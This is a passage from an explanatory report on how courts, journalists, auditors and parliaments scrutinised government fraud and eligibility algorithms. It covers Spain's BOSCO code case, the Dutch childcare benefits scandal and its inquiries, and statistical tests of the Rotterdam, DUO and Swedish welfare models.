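Civio, a Spanish foundation of journalists that monitors public bodies, went to court to obtain the code of BOSCO, a government-owned program. Electricity companies in Spain use BOSCO to check whether applicants qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. An employee enters the applicant's details and the program returns a green or red flag. It gives no reasons for a refusal. Civio said it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the law did not require.

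In September 2018 Civio requested the program's specification, test results and source code, but the ministry did not answer. Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry in February 2019 to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. A judge upheld that position in December 2021, as did the National Court in April 2024.

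By then security had become the main objection to disclosure. The official who ran the computer unit behind BOSCO told the court that an attacker who could read the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to reach tax or social security records, identify victims of gender violence, or run a phishing campaign in the ministry's name. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted another of the listed dangers, that someone might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

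Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed these decisions on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia 1119/2025*. The judges accepted that disclosure carries some risk, but the state's own cryptology centre had described that risk as common to all software. If that risk were enough to justify refusal, no citizen could ever obtain any public source code. The lower court had not weighed the danger against the public interest. The judges added that outside readers can find flaws and get them fixed, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

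The copyright argument was closer. Civio argued that code which applies the law is a kind of legal text and so free of copyright. The judges disagreed, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. The judges still ordered disclosure, because copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, while the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and had no market to protect.

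The ministry had handed over a functional description and a set of test cases, and the lower courts had thought this was enough. The Supreme Court held that a description of what a program should do cannot prove that the program does it. It also gave weight to the lack of any independent authority in Spain that checked whether such programs worked correctly, which left citizens more dependent on seeing the code themselves.

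The ruling has limits. The judges held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, and that a court must weigh the interests in each case. They suggested that the state could reduce the harm from disclosure by making applicants sign a confidentiality undertaking or forbidding them to pass the code on. They gave the security risk less weight because BOSCO does one limited job, so the code of a police or military system would be harder to obtain. Access to source code is also most useful for fixed-rule software. BOSCO's code should follow the eligibility rules, and a reader can compare the two. The code of a trained risk-scoring model would reveal much less on its own.

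At the end of 2025 the government had still not delivered the code, and Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. Civio also counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government.

### Where a court order stops

Court rulings bind the state, unlike a watchdog's recommendations. Examples are the ruling in The Hague and the English Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Lawsuits can also bring victims money. The Australian litigation has committed the government to paying about A$1.4 billion, including the refunds.

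Courts rule only on the claims before them. The SyRI ruling struck down one law, and Rotterdam continued to score its welfare recipients with a separate model until 2021. Reporters later obtained and tested that model, and did more than any court to show how it worked.

A court case also depends on someone who can bring it and bear the risk of losing. A publicly funded legal aid body supported Amato. Gordon Legal ran the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to cover the government's costs if it lost. According to the law firm Maurice Blackburn, Murphy thought commercial litigation funders would probably not have backed the case. A funder did join for the appeal in 2024, after the royal commission had exposed the evidence, and will receive A$35 million from the compensation fund.

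Judges are in a poor position to find out why a scheme went wrong. The SyRI judges, for example, could decide the case without asking who designed the risk model.

Journalists don't face these limits, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. Dutch reporters and a lawyer for the affected families did much to expose the childcare benefits scandal while officials were still denying it. When Australian reporters publicised false debts, Tudge, the human services minister, fought back. Holmes found that he had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems.

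Freedom of information law gives reporters and the public a right to documents, but the agency decides first whether an exemption applies. In 2017, Justin Warren, a technology expert, requested documents on the origins of Robodebt. The case reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which released one of the 12 documents still in dispute, according to Grata Fund, a charity that supports public interest litigation.

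## The Dutch childcare benefits inquiries, 2019–2025

Freedom of information requests achieved more in the Netherlands than Justin Warren's did in Australia. Two Dutch journalists used them to obtain papers on childcare benefits that members of parliament had never seen, and their coverage helped prompt five years of reviews. A committee appointed by the finance ministry carried out the first, followed by the data protection authority, a parliamentary interrogation committee and the courts. A full parliamentary inquiry finished in February 2024. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), roughly "blind to people and the law", blamed ministers, officials, judges and the Tweede Kamer itself, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

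### All or nothing

The childcare allowance dates from 2005 and pays part of a family's childcare costs, with the largest share going to the poorest parents. A benefits agency, which belonged to the tax authority until 2021, paid the money in advance and settled the exact amount after the year ended. It made about eight million benefit payments each month, so it chose to pay quickly and check later. A mistake in one year's details carried over automatically into the next, and when some parents first heard of a problem, they already owed money for several years.

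The agency also read the law to mean that a parent who got any part of a claim wrong had no right to any allowance. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €700 of the remaining €1,000. Scaling the allowance to the costs actually paid would cut it by 3%, so the parents would repay €270. The agency would have reclaimed the full €9,000, even though nearly all of it had gone on childcare.

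The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers from the inquiry committee, lists mistakes that had led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature, a wrong hourly rate and a contract without the child's address. Some debts exceeded €100,000. A childminding agency often handled the paperwork and payments, but the law held the parents responsible for the agency's errors.

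For a time, officials also had instructions to record "intent or gross negligence" against anyone who owed more than €3,000, without looking into the case. Parents with that label lost the right to a repayment plan based on their income, and their monthly instalments were often higher than their earnings.

An anti-fraud operation called CAF targeted "facilitators", the childminding agencies and other intermediaries that officials suspected of helping their clients to cheat. Officials who suspected an agency came to suspect its customers too, including the 232 Eindhoven families in the Dutch Ombudsman's 2017 report. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a parent, told the inquiry in 2023 that her allowance had stopped at once and without explanation. She later saw from her file that staff and the fraud team had discussed the parents at her childcare provider and intended to punish them without mercy.

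Agencies could become suspects on very little evidence. From 2013 to 2016 the tax authority and municipal health inspectors ran a joint project to select childminding agencies for inspection, on the theory that agencies that provided poor childcare would also have irregular finances. The fraud investigators who had suggested the theory advised the government to test it first. Nobody did, and the project passed cases on to CAF.

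### A risk model finished in a long weekend

In August 2009 an internal team told the benefits agency's managers that it saw little reason to suspect structural fraud, although there were many individual cases. By the summer of 2010 officials were talking about systematic fraud and looking for ways to select claimants for checks. One method selected every claim for more than €20,000 a year. The tax authority had borrowed it from its work on sales tax, but among benefit claimants a large allowance usually means a low income, so these checks fell on the poorest parents.

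A memo of July 2010 proposed scoring the people this check had selected. Its sample scoresheet gave 10 points to an applicant with a foreign nationality and 30 to one with Nigerian or Dominican nationality. It added 5 points for a single parent and 10 for a postcode that officials considered risky, and subtracted 50 for savings or a high income. The scoresheet was an example for managers to consider, but it shows what officials thought made a parent risky, three years before the agency had its statistical model.

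The agency wanted to catch wrong claims before it paid them, and in 2013 it chose the consultancy Deloitte to design a model that would do this. On 16 April its managers approved a pilot. Five days later a television programme showed people from Bulgaria defrauding the benefits system, which caused an uproar in the press and parliament. On 25 April the head of the tax authority and two managers decided to speed the work up. Staff developed, tested and switched on the model between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of the king's inauguration.

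Experienced staff proposed the model's indicators, and Deloitte's statistical method then weighed all of them at once to give each claim a score. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the indicators predicted anything. Paul Veringmeier, who led the enforcement team, testified that the team had written no functional design and had not assessed the privacy risks, which he said people did not do at the time.

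The indicators for housing benefit included whether the applicant was Dutch, the living space per person and whether the rent was divisible by ten. Those for childcare included income, being single and the "age" of the applicant's citizen service number. The number shows the year the state issued it, so a number much younger than its holder suggests that the holder immigrated. Dropping nationality from such a model would therefore not have stopped migration background from affecting the scores.

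The model was meant to predict mistakes, but officials treated its output as a sign of fraud. This harmed families because parents with high scores were more likely to be checked, and under the all-or-nothing rule a family could lose the whole year's allowance if a check found one error.

Deloitte says it warned the agency. Sander Koemans, a Deloitte manager, gave the inquiry an internal presentation from 2016 in which the firm noted that the agency was not retraining the model regularly and that agency staff did not understand the scores. The document serves Deloitte's interests, but it dates from well before the scandal.

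The agency's own figures on its high-value checks compare the group at the top with everyone else.

| Characteristic | Highest group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |

People without Dutch nationality made up about 21% of the highest group and under 5% of the rest. The government attributed part of this pattern to demography, since people on low incomes receive the largest allowances, but conceded that it could not rule out bias. Demography explains the income row well, because that row follows almost directly from the €20,000 threshold. It may also explain some of the nationality gap, but measuring how much would require records of how the system scored people and what the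 checks then found.

The agency also passed the scores to the team that screened fraud tips and to CAF, and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. In January 2018 officials were planning to add two indicators from the scores to SyRI, the system that the court in The Hague later stopped.

### Papers that judges, parents and parliament did not get

The Ombudsman's report of August 2017 made the news for a day. Eva González Pérez, the lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, then took the case back to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which thought the case added little to its earlier coverage. In March 2018 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that the tax authority had withheld documents in the case, and members of parliament began to ask questions.

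The press had lacked evidence from inside the tax authority until the summer of 2018, when a whistleblower there gave internal papers to González Pérez and to Jan Kleinnijenhuis, a reporter at the newspaper *Trouw*. The papers indicated that officials had stopped allowances without clear reasons and then seemingly looked for errors. That September Kleinnijenhuis went to one of González Pérez's court hearings and watched the tax authority keep important documents from the judge. Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws joined him, and the two filed freedom of information requests.

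The tax authority's representatives also regularly and wrongly told judges that parents would get a personal repayment plan, so the state would not collect the whole debt. Those parents did not qualify for such a plan and had to repay everything. This matters when assessing the courts, because a judge who believed the assurance had less reason to think the result unbearable.

In November 2019 Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament, went to the tax authority with a group of parents and the press to ask for the parents' files. The files arrived some weeks later with much of the text blacked out. The state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December.

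The most damaging document became public only in late 2020. It was a March 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits agency, advised her superiors that the agency had acted unlawfully towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. She wrote it five months before the Ombudsman's report. Like the 2014 advice on Robodebt, the memo shows that the department already had the right legal answer while outsiders were still looking for it.

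In December 2021, after the scandal had brought down a government, the state secretary wrongly told parliament that the agency's CAF investigations had not used the risk model. A letter of April 2022 corrected this, explaining that the screening team had added the model's scores to its assessments and could pass them on to the CAF investigators.

### Reviewers chosen by the ministry

In mid-2019 the finance ministry appointed an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister. The committee could not compel anyone to cooperate and relied on what the ministry and the agency gave it. In November 2019 it nevertheless reported that officials had treated the Eindhoven parents with "institutional bias" and recommended compensating them. In March 2020 it extended this advice to parents in similar investigations and to others whom the strict rules had hit hard.

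Until 2018 Donner had been vice-president of the Council of State, who runs it despite the title. The Council's judicial division is the highest court for childcare allowance cases, and it had approved the all-or-nothing rule throughout his time there. He did not sit as a judge in those cases, but he was a poor choice to explain why parents had lost them, and his committee's findings are better evidence on the tax authority than on the courts.

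The committee got parents their first promise of money well before any body with stronger powers had reported. It was less useful to the public. In December 2019 the benefits agency gave the committee the figures on who were placed in the highest group, but parliament did not receive them until December 2021.

Ministers also commissioned consultants. KPMG examined a tax authority blacklist in 2020 and found that it broke privacy law, and PwC reconstructed what had happened to Palmen's memo in 2021. Consultants can read large archives quickly, but the client sets the question and they cannot compel former officials to testify. Dutch ministries were also used to hiring such firms to build systems, as the benefits agency had done with Deloitte.

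### The data protection authority

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, was the first reviewer with legal powers of its own. It investigated the use of nationality after a complaint from González Pérez and reported in July 2020 that the benefits agency had broken the law in three ways. The agency had kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model for childcare allowance at least from March 2016 to October 2018, and used nationality when it searched for organised fraud.

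The authority called the last two practices discriminatory. A model may treat groups differently if there is an objective reason, and here there was none. Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chair, told the inquiry in 2023 that people do not need to be Dutch to receive an allowance, so whether they were Dutch had no bearing on their claim. This argument does not depend on how much weight the indicator carried in the score, so the authority could reach a firm conclusion without showing how many parents the model had harmed.

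In late 2021 the authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for the three violations. In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million over the blacklist, on which the tax authority had registered more than 270,000 people as possible fraudsters, often without their knowledge. The fines were largely symbolic, because a ministry pays with public money that returns to the state. Their value was in the findings, which later reviewers could cite as settled law, though the findings did not identify who had put nationality into the model.

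### Witnesses under oath

In July 2020 the Tweede Kamer set up an interrogation committee under Chris van Dam, a Christian Democrat. An interrogation committee is a short form of parliamentary inquiry that centres on public hearings, where witnesses must appear and testify under oath. The committee questioned officials and ministers, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte, for two weeks in November and reported on 17 December 2020.

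The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that parents had never had a chance. The committee held parliament and the courts responsible as well as the tax authority, and urged every branch of the state to examine its own role.

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a faster political result than any other review of a government AI system produced in this period. The resignation was a lighter sanction than it appeared, because an election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he returned as prime minister.

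The committee had established what happened to the parents, but because it worked quickly, it had not found out how officials came to select people by nationality, where the agency had sent their data, or what part members of parliament had played. In February 2021 the Tweede Kamer voted for a full inquiry to answer these questions.

### Judges on their own judgments

The courts were also open to serious criticism. For years the Council of State's judges had held that the law required full repayment. The Rotterdam district court ruled otherwise several times, and the Council overturned its rulings on appeal each time. Judges from several courts also raised the problem with the Council at an informal meeting. The Council responded only with another equally strict judgment, without further explanation. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation of the same statute.

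In the autumn of 2021, the district courts and the Council each responded to the interrogation committee's call with their own review. The district judges concluded that they had followed the Council's line for too long and protected parents too little. The Council's judges concluded that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

These reports were candid for a court, since courts rarely discuss their own judgments. But the Council did not say the earlier judgments were wrong, and the parliamentary inquiry criticized this in 2024. The inquiry argued that if the judges could read the law more leniently in 2019, they could have done so all along. It considered it serious that the Council still would not admit this.

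In the judges' defence, the wording of the law was unclear, the government defended the harshest reading of it, and the files that reached the courts were often incomplete. But the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security cases, was working under a comparably harsh law when it ended the standard fine of 100% in November 2014, which makes it difficult to argue that judges could do nothing. The inquiry faulted the tribunal too, for not applying the same proportionality test to repayments.

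The Council of State also advises on bills, and in 2005 its advisers urged the government to put a hardship clause into the benefits act. The government refused, and the Council's judges then spent years ruling on cases in which such a clause would have helped.

The Netherlands also asked the Venice Commission for an outside opinion. In October 2021 the commission concluded that a state can follow its own rules to the letter and still violate the rule of law if the consequences are irrational, unreasonable, unfair or oppressive. This directly answered the defence that officials and judges had merely applied the statute. The commission also advised the Dutch to consider letting judges test statutes against the constitution, which the constitution forbids. It had the least at stake of all the reviewers, but it could not demand documents and its advice was not binding.

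### The full inquiry

A full inquiry is the strongest instrument the Dutch parliament has. The committee could demand documents and written information from anyone, and witnesses at its public hearings had to attend and testify under oath. It started work in February 2022 with eight members from eight parties. Its task was to explain thirty years of policy on benefit fraud, up to February 2021, focusing on the benefits agency and the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits.

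The budget was €3.1 million, small compared with the roughly A$30 million for the Robodebt commission. The law required the interior ministry to provide this money to parliament, so the cabinet funded an investigation of itself but could not choose the amount. The planned staff included a clerk, a legal adviser, six researchers and one data analyst.

The committee's main difficulty was getting documents. It sent its first demands in February 2022, and fourteen organisations eventually received at least one. The answers came in about 75 batches, the last of them in November 2023. The committee attributed the delay partly to the breadth of its questions and partly to the state of the archives. The government had no common system for keeping email, and the tax authority no longer had many of its old mailboxes because their retention periods had run out. Ministries told the committee that they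 could not guarantee they would find everything. The delay pushed the final report back by three months, past a general election.

Missing records hindered the committee's work on the risk model most. The finance ministry supplied scorecards for 2014 to 2019, two training databases and some of the software that linked files together. It did not supply the model's input, the model itself or the results of its runs. The committee could not tell from this material whether the training cases had shaped the scores, and it gave up on reconstructing the model. A legal power to demand files is of little use if the agency has not kept them. The missing records also left the government's claim about demography untested.

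Testimony was easier to get. The committee held 118 private interviews, in which witnesses spoke voluntarily and not under oath, and then 40 public hearings between 6 September and 5 October 2023. Several employers tried to monitor the private interviews by sending the same adviser with one employee after another, which let them learn what staff said and what the committee was asking. In one case the committee's staff had to step in before a witness could choose an adviser freely.

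The committee handled its draft much more carefully than the Australian Ombudsman did with his in 2017. Officials from eleven ministries and agencies could read the factual passages, with all conclusions and recommendations removed. They did so inside the parliament building, under supervision and a duty of secrecy, and wrote their suggestions on a form. The committee made some factual and technical corrections as a result, but the process gave departments no opportunity to co-write the findings.

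### What it found and what it left alone

According to the Tweede Kamer report, governments had designed bad laws and left known faults in place, in some cases for nearly twenty years. The benefits agency had acted unlawfully, the courts had failed to protect people, and officials had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. Money recovered in the search for fraud was supposed to cover the extra staff and the budget cuts, which encouraged agencies to look for fraud where there was none. The committee warned that a similar scandal could happen again "tomorrow" because the causes remained.

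The committee did not examine compensation, which a permanent parliamentary committee was following, but it did say that the payments were going badly. It also did not study how municipalities enforced benefit rules, so Rotterdam's welfare model was outside its scope.

The Dutch reviews established that the model discriminated but not whether anyone meant it to, which was their largest omission. After publication, members of parliament asked whether officials had knowingly used nationality to single people out. The committee replied that it could not say because it had not investigated anyone's intentions. It could have asked about them under oath but chose not to. Its chair wrote in the foreword that the committee had cared more about why things happened than about who was to blame. Prosecutors had already declined, in January 2021, to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

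In the same written answers, the committee corrected some trivial errors. It had given a senator the wrong party, described a lawyer inaccurately and left that lawyer's book out of its sources. A clarification about CAF, the anti-fraud team, mattered more. The chapter on data had used the name both for the team and for everyone in the tax authority who had worked on such cases, and the committee explained that it had meant the wider group. Readers who thought the chapter was only about the team would have blamed too few people. The committee said that none of this altered its conclusions.

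### Parliament's verdict on parliament

The inquiry's members sat in the parliament they were judging, and several belonged to parties that had voted for the laws in question. To address this, the committee questioned current and former members of parliament and published an appendix showing how each party had voted. It also asked researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to study how the public debate over fraud had developed, because members of parliament had taken part in it.

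The committee found that a majority in parliament had failed both as lawmakers and as a check on the government, and that individual MPs had pushed for harsher treatment of claimants. These findings deserve some trust because the committee was criticizing its own institution and because all eight of its members, from the right-wing liberal VVD to the left-wing BIJ1, agreed on them.

Despite that unanimity, the committee's membership was unstable. Two members were replaced during the work, one of them twice. According to the report's list of changes, the committee had no Christian Democrat from 7 February to 6 July 2023, when almost all of the private interviews took place. The Christian Democrats had been in many of the cabinets under examination. Five members, including the chair, Salima Belhaj, did not return to parliament after the November 2023 election. The remaining three finished the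 report under Michiel van Nispen, a Socialist.

Some members had also been involved in the case before they investigated it. Leijten, who had taken the parents to the tax authority, sat on the interrogation committee and then led the group that prepared the full inquiry. She knew the material better than almost anyone, but she was not neutral.

The Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* records a debate in April 2024 that showed a more basic weakness. When a report does not name names, each party can decide that it was one of the better ones. Luc Stultiens of the Green–Labour alliance and Jimmy Dijk of the Socialists both objected to blaming "the Chamber" as a whole, because some members had raised the alarm and the cabinet had often reassured the rest. Dijk had a point, but the three colleagues he named as having seen the problem early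 were all from his own party. Stultiens was more open, saying that his party could not claim to have made no mistakes.

He also passed on a complaint from Controle Alt Delete, a group that campaigns against ethnic profiling, that the report had given the subject too little attention. But the report describes the nationality indicators in detail and notes that the Dutch human rights institute and the cabinet had both found institutional racism at the tax authority. The complaint is a fairer criticism of the committee's decision to leave out intentions.

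A parliament can evidently investigate itself and criticize its own conduct. It is less good at identifying what individual members and parties did. Unlike a judge or an ombudsman, a parliament that accepts the findings must then make the government act on them, even though most of its members support that government.

### Nineteen recommendations

The Tweede Kamer voted in April 2024 to adopt all 19 of the committee's recommendations. The far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy were the only parties to vote against them. The PVV was the largest party in the house and was about to enter government.

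The outgoing cabinet left the answer to its successor in a letter of June 2024, and the new cabinet replied by letter on 5 December, more than nine months after the inquiry's report. Both letters appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024). The second lists some real changes, most of which predate the report. The benefits agency had halted its intensive checks in 2019 and 2020 because the safeguards were inadequate. It had also dropped the all-or-nothing rule, could reduce repayments that were too harsh, and now let people respond before it made a decision.

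Other plans had not yet taken effect. The cabinet wanted to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer have an allowance to repay. It proposed to abolish administrative fines for omissions, which can be honest mistakes, and to lower the maximum fine for deliberate offences. The agency had begun to bring back intensive checks in stages. The cabinet defended the use of risk selection, but on conditions that the 2013 model had largely not met. Officials were to base their models on research, monitor them, and check some people at random to avoid tunnel vision.

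The Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* gives Stultiens's tally of the recommendations, which he went through one by one in a debate in early 2025. He was an opposition member and wanted more from the cabinet, but his list is specific. By his count, the cabinet had sent several proposals for further study, including abolishing the whole benefits system and a law that would let people challenge discrimination by the state. It had refused others outright, including a larger budget for the data protection authority, a right to personal contact with an official, and a longer period for objections (the committee had wanted twelve months).

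Money was the main obstacle to replacing the benefits system. The cabinet wanted to do this within the existing budget and without changing how income was distributed. Stultiens argued that these conditions could not both be met, because any new system leaves some households worse off unless the state pays to compensate them. The cabinet acknowledged part of this when it wrote that a simpler system would either cost more or give people less support.

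Palmen, whose memo had gone unused for three years, was by then the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. The cabinet in which she served fell in June 2025, before it could carry out its reform of taxes and benefits. Parents were still claiming the childcare allowance in 2026, and the direct payments meant to replace it were not due until 2029.

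## Testing the fraud models themselves, 2021–2026

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry never learned from files and sworn witnesses how the childcare benefits risk model had scored parents. The data protection authority had been able to judge the model from files alone because it openly used nationality. Most models are harder to judge on paper, because a developer can leave out nationality but include a proxy for it, such as a claimant's postcode or command of Dutch. Officials who see one file at a time cannot notice the effect, so they can honestly testify that the model treats everyone alike. Conversely, an indicator that looks alarming on paper may barely affect the scores.

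To find out whether a model discriminates, someone has to count whom it flags and how often it is wrong about them.

### Two groups of 1,000 claimants

Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 1,000 claimants and has overpaid 50 people in each. Its model flags 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. Officials check everyone the model flagged and find 25 overpaid people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
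|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 25 | 25 |
| Flagged by mistake | 75 | 175 |
| False-positive rate | 75/950 = 7.9% | 175/950 = 18.4% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags. Each group has 950 people with correct claims, and those in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to be investigated. If the agency published only the incorrect claims it caught, it would report 25 from each group and appear to treat them equally.

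An investigator needs to know whom the model flagged, which group each person belongs to, and what checks would find among the people it did not flag. Agencies often don't know the last of these because they inspect the people with the highest scores. In the example, the model missed 25 overpaid people in each group, and nobody will learn of them unless the agency also checks some claimants at random. Without random checks, no one can disprove an agency's claim that group B gets more flags because its members make more mistakes.

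The random sample also has to be fairly large. A sample of 200 people from group A would contain 10 overpaid people on average, but could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance. With samples of that size, an agency could hardly tell a group in which 3% of people are overpaid from one in which 7% are.

Even complete data may not settle whether a model is fair. Suppose that 100 people in group B were overpaid and that the model's 200 flags in that group caught 50 of them. A flag would now be right a quarter of the time in both groups, and the model would catch half of the overpaid people in each. The agency could reasonably say that a flag means the same thing in both groups. But the model would still wrongly flag 150 of the 900 people in group B with correct claims, or 16.7%, against 7.9% in group A. When groups differ in the share of people overpaid, no model that makes mistakes can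 equalise all these rates, so someone has to choose which one matters most.

The law gives limited guidance. Dutch public bodies have had a handbook on non-discriminatory design since 2021, and several sets of practical guidelines have followed. According to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure what role quantitative tests should play.

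### What the national auditors could check

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, got access to government algorithms without a dispute. It drew up a list of basic requirements for them in 2021 and then applied the list to nine systems in use. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met the requirements and six did not. According to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, the auditors saw the models themselves and could generally explain how they worked.

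The auditors asked who was responsible for each system, how the agency monitored it, what personal data it used and who could change the code. They rated the risk that remained after the agency's precautions, and failed any system with a high remaining risk on an important point. The three that passed were all technically simple. One matches traffic fines to number plates, another alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong, and the third helps decide whether a driver is medically fit.

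Three others, including the benefits agency's system for housing benefit, failed mainly because the agencies could not show who had access to the data and the code. The remaining three, run by the police, the migration service and the identity data office, had wider problems. The identity data office had bought software to check the quality of passport photographs but did not know which features the software judged, so it could not tell whether the software rejected some people's photographs more often than others'.

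This kind of audit is much better at finding missing safeguards than at finding discrimination. Most of the nine organisations ran no checks for bias and did not routinely have staff who could. The auditors could say only that they could not rule bias out. They had also chosen the systems for their risk, so they warned against treating six failures out of nine as the failure rate across the whole government.

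The auditors had also selected the childcare benefits risk model, but the benefits agency stopped using it in July 2020, before the audit began. They pointed out that switching off such a model has drawbacks. The agency needed more staff to check claims by hand, and in a separate case, care budget providers lost warnings of possible misuse when a health minister halted a promising trial.

The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict that promise (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Like most watchdogs, the court could not order either body to act.

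Two years later the auditors asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations listed 433 current or past systems, 167 of them experiments. They had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems, and had entered only 5% in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their own systems as low risk. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it cannot show how well any system works, but it does show that most organisations could have told an investigator little about their systems.

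### Rotterdam's model on the reporters' computers

Journalists have no right to see government models, and most who ask for them do not get them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare fraud models. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released a working model, so Lighthouse Reports (2023) centred the series on that city. WIRED co-published the results.

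Rotterdam had scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients since 2017 with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped to build. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It ran each record through 500 decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Each new tree was built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The city sent the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. Some had to show bank statements, and others had inspectors in their homes.

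The city first gave the reporters the source code, the list of variables and its own performance reports, and about a year later the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts. Much of the best-known test of a government fraud model depended on these records. Rotterdam confirmed it had released them by mistake and asked the reporters to delete them. Lighthouse Reports took legal advice and kept them until publication, relying on the journalism exemption in European data protection law.

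With the records and the model, the reporters could test how a single characteristic affected people's scores. They made two copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic, for example by listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other. They then compared the scores, and any difference had to come from the characteristic they had changed.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the top tenth, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The reporters also built profiles that combined several characteristics. The model flagged more than five times as many people when they turned everyone into a migrant mother as when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man. The profiles are artificial and exaggerate what happens to typical claimants, since few people have every trait at once, but they show which way the model leaned.

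The reporters could not calculate false-positive rates because Rotterdam withheld the labels showing whether investigators had found a breach of the rules in each case. Lighthouse therefore could not rule out that some of the flagged groups did break the rules more often. There was other evidence against the model. Age affected the scores more than any other variable, and the young scored highest, yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative selection would have included about 880. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing".

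Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had shown much the same. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city also confirmed that staff never used a script the developers had written to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given sex, age or district.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that a close reading of the model's categories and the history of Dutch welfare policy would have revealed its biases before the city switched it on, without anyone running it. The record partly supports them. Rotterdam's municipal audit office had criticised the language variable in 2021 without the reporters' experiments, and its report had already led to questions in the national parliament. But their chapter wrongly credits the journalists with ending the model in 2023,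 two years after the city had stopped using it. Reading the categories also cannot show how much each one affects the score. In Rotterdam, whether a person was single had little effect, while the length of their last relationship had more, which few readers would have guessed.

### Students who lived too near their parents

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a much simpler profile from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students' addresses to check, because students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those registered close to their parents' home, and did not include origin as a criterion.

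In June 2023 reporters from the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster NOS and the investigative newsroom Investico asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO, and found that nearly all had a migration background. This was a strong warning, but students who hire a lawyer are not typical of everyone DUO checked, so it was weak evidence about the whole group. DUO could not easily look for the same pattern in its own files, since it did not record where students' families came from.

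Statistics Netherlands held data on students' origins. The non-profit Algorithm Audit, which examined the profile with DUO's cooperation, had the statistics office compare DUO's selections with its population records and return only totals, without disclosing any individual student's origin. The totals confirmed that students with a non-European background were over-represented. PwC, working for the education ministry, also concluded in 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and the minister apologised. That November his successor announced repayments of about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

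The student case shows that an agency that does not record ethnicity can still test for discrimination by asking a body that holds the records to do the matching. Agencies commonly use their lack of ethnicity data as an excuse not to test. DUO had used its profile for about 11 years without asking for such a match.

### The Swedish model and its missing code

In October 2021 Lighthouse Reports asked the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about the models it used to choose benefit claims for investigation. Over the next three years the agency turned down nearly every request, even for the number of people its models had flagged. The reporters went to court twice. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, when reporters asked for information that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, officials replied that it was confidential.

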